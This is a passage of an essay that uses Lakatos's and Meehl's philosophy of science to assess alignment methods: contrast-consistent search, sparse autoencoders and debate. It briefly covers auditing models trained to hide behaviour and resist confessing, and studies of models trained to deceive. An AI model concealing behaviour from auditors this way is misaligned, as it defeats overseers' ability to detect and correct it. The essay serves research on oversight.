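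Critics can overstate the result too. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles that training. It succeeded in over 80% of runs on those models, but hidden behaviour in a real model may not come from such training. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow, deliberately added behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

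In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team had already said it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need less access or cost less up front, but thought these methods might not be enough for future models. AuditBench supports the doubt about SAEs. Its hardest models would be a good place to test whether SAEs help where the other methods fall short, because those methods hardly help there.

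So far, SAEs have had their best results in text analysis. They have not yet beaten good alternatives at auditing, which matters more to alignment.

### Removing a cue without labels for it

Marks wanted to use interpretability for a different purpose, in cases where people know that a model relies on the wrong thing but lack the data to isolate it. He called this "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition".

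His own demonstration was the gender-reliant classifier that Marks and colleagues had corrected in 2024 with SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained the classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which profession and gender were perfectly correlated, so the data didn't determine which of the two the classifier should learn. A person then read descriptions of the latents that the classifier relied on and removed the ones related to gender. The classifier became better at recognising professions in balanced data, although nobody had given it examples of female professors or male nurses.

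In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, critics instead deleted the gendered words from the biased data, trained a probe on the remaining text and tested it on balanced data. Its accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced data, which should have had an advantage. The figures come from a single random seed, and the critics used a different model because the approach worked less well on the original one. Still, they had good reason to call the task too simple to validate SHIFT.

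The baseline was also fair, because it used the same information as SHIFT. With both, a person knew that gender was the problem but had no labels for it. SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, which deleting words can't do. But Marks didn't rely on that argument, and said he was unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering such cues.

Marks's purpose fits badly with the distinction that Peng and colleagues drew. They recommend SAEs mainly for cases where people don't know which concept they need, but SHIFT acts on gender, which is a known concept in this task. Both may be right, but successful hypotheses about headlines don't support Marks's purpose, and a proponent who cites them for it has changed the purpose again.

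Marks's more important example is a model that could be telling people either what it thinks is correct or what they think is correct, the same ambiguity that affected CCS. The baseline that matched SHIFT on the biographies would not work here because there is no list of words to delete.

One participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice, arguing that anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into creating the missing data. This is plainly right for the biographies, because researchers can find biographies of male nurses. It is partly right even for Marks's harder example, because researchers could ask the model questions that experts can answer but the model's raters usually get wrong, and see which answer it gives.

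That would show what the model does on questions that somebody can answer. It might behave differently on questions that nobody can answer, and it is impossible to make labelled examples of those.

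## Judging a series of replies over several years

Each reply to a negative result can be reasonable even when the series as a whole is not. A proponent might blame one failure on the data, the next on the size of the model and a third on the baseline, and have a fair point every time. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such a series as a whole in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

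### Revisions that predict and revisions that absorb

Lakatos called a theory and its successive revisions a research programme. Its hard core consists of the claims that its supporters refuse to give up. Their other assumptions form a protective belt, and when a test fails, they change something in the belt. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. When observations seemed to contradict these laws, Newtonians kept them and usually argued that the interpretation of the observations was wrong.

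Anyone can protect a theory this way, so Lakatos set two conditions for the revisions. Each should predict a new fact, one that was unlikely or impossible given what people already believed, and occasionally such a prediction should come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that doesn't is degenerating. Rubin (2025) notes in an article on failed replications that people who take this approach concede that no result can logically refute a theory.

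The physicist Hendrik Lorentz's revision of ether theory only accounted for a failed prediction. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the wind that the Earth's motion should produce through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Lorentz suggested that motion through the ether changes the dimensions of bodies, which would hide the effect. He admitted that nobody could test this at the time. Einstein's theory explained the same result and also predicted many facts that nobody had suspected.

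It can take a long time to tell which kind of revision one is looking at. In 1815, the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and his supporters blamed impure samples. They spent much of the century improving purification, and some gave up. In the twentieth century, scientists found that an element can contain atoms of different weights that behave identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical method could have separated them. Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to drop Prout's programme. But that conclusion relies on hindsight, because the supporters of a false theory could have blamed impure samples for just as long.

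According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos later accepted Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact also counts as new if nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades, but Einstein had built his theory to solve other problems, so it deserved credit for explaining the oddity. The same idea helps in judging alignment methods. Researchers designed gated SAEs to remove shrinkage, so the absence of shrinkage shows only that the design works as intended. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing a gender cue from a classifier, which is more impressive because their inventors had designed them to deal with absorption.

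### Earning the right to a defence

The psychologist Paul Meehl accepted most of this, but asked when a theory deserves so much effort. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he answered that it must already have "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be a strange coincidence if it were wrong. A theory of the weather gains almost no support by correctly predicting that it will rain next April. It gains more by predicting which five days it will rain, and more still by predicting the amounts.

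A precise prediction can earn credit even when it narrowly fails. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory predicts that it is above 0, and another that it is between 0.1 and 0.3. The measured value is 0.4. Only the first prediction is correct, but the second allowed just a tenth of the possible range and missed by only a twentieth of it. On Meehl's view, the second theory deserves more attention.

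In psychology, a successful vague prediction gives a theory little support, because almost everything is related to almost everything else. Meehl and a colleague tested every pair of variables in one large dataset and found that 92% were significantly related. A model's activations pose a similar problem, since untrained CCS probes and dictionaries of random directions have both classified text surprisingly well. Beating chance at reading something from activations therefore gives a method very little support.

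None of the three methods had much evidence in its favor when the failures began. CCS owed most of its surprising accuracy to the contrast pairs, debate had a theorem and a game with six pixels, and SAEs had readable latents, which researchers can also get from untrained networks. The best evidence for SAEs came later, when Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a planned rhyme in a model's activations. The finding was unexpected, and a further experiment confirmed it.

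### The record so far

The table lists the main exchanges by year. Proponents did not always state a prediction, so the third column gives what their reply implied.

| Negative result | Reply | What the reply predicted | Tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, 2023: 20 directions work about equally well | 2023: they may all sort statements alike | The directions agree even on questions people get wrong | Not on such questions | Open |
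| CCS, 2023: probes follow "Banana" or Alice | 2023: the data are artificial (critics raised this themselves) | Failures fade on natural data | 2026 | They persisted |
| CCS, 2023: the same | 2024: cluster-norm removes distractions | Probes ignore distractions | 2026, with a more natural distraction | No appreciable improvement |
| CCS, 2023: a low loss is no sign of truth | 2025: ICM seeks labels that predict one another | Such labels are as useful as correct ones | 2025 | Held on several standard tasks |
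| SAEs, by 2024: shrinkage | 2024: gated SAEs | No shrinkage | 2024 | Held |
| SAEs, 2024: absorption | 2024: Matryoshka SAEs | Less absorption | 2025 | Held, with other gains |
| SAEs, 2025: steering loses to prompting | 2025: choose latents by their effect on output | Better steering | 2025 | Better, but about half of prompting's score |
| SAEs, 2025: probes lose at spotting harmful requests | 2025: people should choose the latents | Chosen latents work better on new data | Partly, 2025, with models choosing | Small gains on two tasks |
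| SAEs, 2025: the same | 2025: use SAEs to discover unknown concepts | SAEs find what other methods miss | 2025 and 2026 | Good results on text, little benefit in auditing |
| Debate, 2020: obfuscated arguments | 2023 and 2025: new protocols with theorems | Obfuscation stops paying | Not on obfuscated arguments | Proved under assumptions, open in practice |
| Debate, 2022: one turn does not help | 2022: add rebuttals | Arguments help judges | 2022 | Failed |
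| Debate, 2022: two turns do not help | 2023: hide the story and allow more rounds | Debate helps judges | 2023 and 2024 | Beat consultancy by 10 points both times |
| Debate, 2023: no gain with GPT-4 | 2023: GPT-4 argues too poorly | Better debaters bring a gain | 2024 | Held, with the best of 16 arguments |

Counting successes in the last column would be a poor way to compare the methods. The predictions attached to repairs of SAEs came true most reliably, but they were mostly about SAEs themselves, and people wanted SAEs in order to learn about language models. Whether a row helps a programme depends on the claims in that programme's hard core.

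### Choosing the hard core

Any programme looks progressive if its hard core is a weak enough claim. If the core of CCS is that activations contain some information about truth, every accurate probe supports it and no theorem about the loss can count against it. Similarly, almost no result could count against debate if its core is that criticism sometimes helps people judge.

Critics can cheat too, by defining a method too narrowly. If they treat the exact loss formula as the core of CCS, or the 2018 rules as the core of debate, they can describe every improvement as giving up the method.

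Lakatos gives limited help here, because he says that a hard core develops slowly by trial and error, and he lets historians reconstruct it afterwards. In a later essay, he includes electron spin in the physicist Niels Bohr's programme of 1913 because it fits the original outline naturally, although Bohr may not have thought of spin then. A proponent who did the same for an alignment method could claim almost any later success as part of the plan.

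A better rule for alignment methods is to treat as the core whichever claim in an early statement of the method would, if lost, remove the main reason for using it. For CCS, the core is the claim that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. For SAEs as a route to complete understanding, it is the claim that a model's activations are made of definite concepts and that training for sparse reconstruction finds them. For debate, it is Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

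### CCS and other unsupervised methods

With that core, CCS itself is a degenerating programme. It began with a surprising success in 2022, but no later revision has correctly predicted a new fact about truth in language models. The term would be unfair as a criticism of its inventors, who did not make one excuse after another for CCS and do not appear to have defended it against the theorems at all.

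The best defense of CCS is that its critics tested it on the wrong models. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind results argued that a model trained only to predict human text has no knowledge of its own and just simulates human writers. It might develop its own view only after further training to act as a consistent assistant. If so, CCS should resist distractions much better on models with that training, which few of the tests used. But Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that if a model only simulates writers, it is even less likely to store its own knowledge in a special way.

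Unsupervised consistency methods in general deserve a separate verdict. Their hard core is the claim that some property researchers can check without labels distinguishes what a model knows from everything else it represents. In 2025, ICM matched the performance of training on correct labels, so the programme is progressive as a way to get accurate labels on questions with known answers. It has not yet made comparable progress on telling a model's knowledge from the opinions of others.

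Farquhar and colleagues gave a reason to expect that to stay difficult. A capable system will probably represent other agents, including some that are nearly identical to itself. To reason about whether it might be mistaken, it could represent an agent that shares all its views except on the point in question. Both sets of views would be coherent, so a coherence test could not tell them apart. The researchers found it moderately plausible that systems store their own knowledge in a distinctive way, but they tried and failed to think of a property that would reveal it. A defender can fairly answer that ICM is young and that a few researchers' failure to think of a property is weak evidence that none exists.

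### SAEs as a theory and as a tool

SAEs look like a degenerating programme if the goal is complete understanding. The repairs have not made a complete decomposition look achievable. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practice.

Newton's example suggests a kinder reading. He began with a model he knew was false, in which a single point-like planet circled a fixed sun. He then let the sun and the planet move around a common centre, added more planets, and replaced the points with solid balls. For most of this work he paid little attention to observations. One could likewise see gated and Matryoshka SAEs as planned steps from a crude model to a good one, and their remaining failures as unimportant for now.

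The comparison fails because Newton could work out from his own theory what to correct next. For instance, his third law implies that the sun can't be fixed. Researchers can infer much less from the theory behind SAEs about which defect to correct next or how many remain, so nobody can say how far the present designs are from the goal.

Prout's story gives SAE researchers better grounds for a different hope. His supporters were right about atoms but wrong to rely on chemical purification, and physicists working on another problem found the solution. Language models may likewise have definite concepts that some other technique will find. Smith and colleagues still call interpreting the concepts in activations a crucial problem, even though they moved to other work, such as comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

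SAEs have slowly improved as tools. They now steer better and can suggest hypotheses about text. The best argument against this favourable reading is their poor result in auditing. They are also expensive to train. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who want only a useful tool might accept lower-quality SAEs that cost less to train, or try other ways of clustering activations. A programme that aims to find the true concepts could not accept the lower quality.

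### Debate

Debate has the most progressive record of the three. After the failures of 2022, its proponents named conditions under which it should work, and a second team confirmed the result with other judges and debaters. The suggestion that GPT-4 argued too poorly gained support within a year, when debate beat consultancy with stronger debaters. The later theorems are also more informative because they cover debaters with limited computing power.

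A sceptic can interpret the same replies less favourably. Hiding the story from the judge lowered the score that debate had to beat, quotations may explain much of debate's advantage, and prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to succeed only for stable arguments.

That last complaint resembles an example from Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics. An old conjecture holds that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One can rescue the conjecture by restricting it to solids without holes, but it then covers fewer solids, and some of those it excludes obey the formula. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and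 10 faces, which gives 2.

The stability condition has the same two drawbacks, but it is better than an untestable defence. Stability is defined without reference to whether debate succeeds, so someone could measure it in advance and find that the theorem's guarantee fails in practice. The sceptical reading will become the better one if proponents keep adding conditions and nobody tests whether real arguments meet them.

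### Whether the standard ever tells anyone to stop

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied in the same volume that Lakatos's standard has practical force only with a time limit, and is otherwise a "verbal ornament", because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But whatever the limit, one can ask why not wait a little longer.

Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. He wrote that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its "poor public record" or deceive themselves about the risk.

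Someone who works on CCS today does nothing wrong by hoping for a breakthrough, but it would be wrong to cite the 2022 results to a funder without mentioning the theorems and the later tests.

Lakatos also thought that research foundations should refuse to fund a degenerating programme, and that journals should reject papers that merely restate its position or explain away the evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unresolved problem with this advice. If funders follow it, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody has to act on the verdict, Lakatos can call a programme degenerating but can't stop anyone from supporting it.

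A research programme can recover after being judged degenerating. In 1974, Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, passed that judgement on the environmental programme, which tried to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment. In 1987, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

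Debate might have suffered from a strict funder too. By the end of 2022, two of the table's experiments on human judges had been published, and both had failed, including the one that tested the most promising repair. Ending funding then would have prevented the experiment that worked a year later. Lakatos could reply that he wanted young programmes sheltered for a while, but he did not say for how long, which is the question Feyerabend raised.

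No rule based only on the record of replies can determine when to stop working on a method, because that also depends on what else people could do with their time. The DeepMind team set a sensible example when it turned to other work without claiming that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could never succeed or that others should stop working on them.

Lakatos's advice to journals fits alignment research badly. An open record requires somebody to publish the failures, and a method's supporters are often among the people most likely to test it carefully. Journals should welcome another paper on a method that has done poorly if it reports a fair test, whatever the result.

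### Engineering methods and physical theories

An alignment method has to be ready before people rely on the systems it is meant to check. "It may yet succeed" is therefore a weaker defence of debate than it was of Prout's theory of atoms, because chemists could wait a century for the answer.

A method can also succeed in two ways, by being useful or by leading to new facts, and it can do either without the other. Meehl thinks an ordinary significance test is enough when people want to know only whether one drug or fertiliser works better than another, and that the theory behind the product then doesn't matter. By that standard, a company that wants to screen out harmful requests can simply pick the linear probe.

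Directly comparing a tool with its alternatives is the right standard wherever someone can check the results. It is also quicker to apply than Lakatos's standard, under which researchers replace a theory only when they have a better one, because a tool nearly always has an alternative already, even if that is only asking the model.

But CCS and debate are meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. Success on checkable questions supports using them on uncheckable ones only if a good explanation of why they work would apply to both. To be trusted, that explanation needs to have predicted things that would otherwise be surprising. Engineers therefore can't ignore the theory for these uses, and it is fair to demand of them what Lakatos and Meehl demanded of physicists and psychologists.

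### Making later judgements easier

Proponents and critics could settle much of this sooner if they wrote down their predictions before running a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts a long disagreement among philosophers about whether the timing matters. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impress mainly the ignorant. Mill had a point, because the logical relation between a theory and a result doesn't depend on which came first. But the order still matters to a reader judging a reply, because someone who has seen the result can choose among many explanations and mention only the one that fits.

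The most useful predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong. Burns did this well when he put a number on how hard it would be to pick the right truth-like feature, because Roger could then compare it with his own, much higher estimate. If Burns had said only that the problem seemed manageable, nobody could have told how far apart they were. A range is often specific enough. A proponent of debate might predict that judges of real scientific questions will gain 10 to 20 points from debate when the debaters can show them verified evidence.

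It also helps if people say what would change their minds. Farquhar and colleagues published a list of such things for unsupervised consistency methods. They disagreed with the inventors of CCS most clearly over whether anyone had shown that the model's own knowledge was among the features CCS recovered. They also set two minimum requirements for any method of this kind:

- The features it finds must not also be associated with properties other than knowledge.
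- The features must reflect what this particular model knows, and not knowledge in general.

These conditions are demanding but fair, because they follow from what the methods were meant to do. An agreed set of test questions would make the conditions easier to apply. The researchers said they would like to see one, but they disagreed about how feasible such work is.

Smith and colleagues were vaguer about SAEs. They could imagine returning to the subject if they found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on some of the core problems. They had already praised Matryoshka SAEs for substantial progress on absorption, so it is hard to tell how much more they would need. They could have named a score on their own test of harmful requests, which they had designed partly to measure later SAEs. For example, if the condition were that a new SAE come close to the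 linear probe on the out-of-distribution requests, everyone could tell when it had been met.

Joint tests go further, because both sides agree in advance on what counts as a fair baseline, how much help each method gets and which questions to use. The loser then has much less room to say that someone measured the wrong thing. For the dispute over SAE probes, Marks and the DeepMind team could agree on a dataset and on the score that would count as a win for SAEs, and each side could write down how likely it thinks that win is. If Marks said 80% and the team said 20%, a win would favour his view by four to one and a loss would favour the team's by the same ratio.

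Parts of this already happen informally. Marks tested the explanation of the "Banana" result that he had doubted, and the researchers who found the error in the prover-estimator theorem helped to fix it. In both cases, the doubters worked on the same precise question as the people who had made the claim, and both sides accepted the answer.
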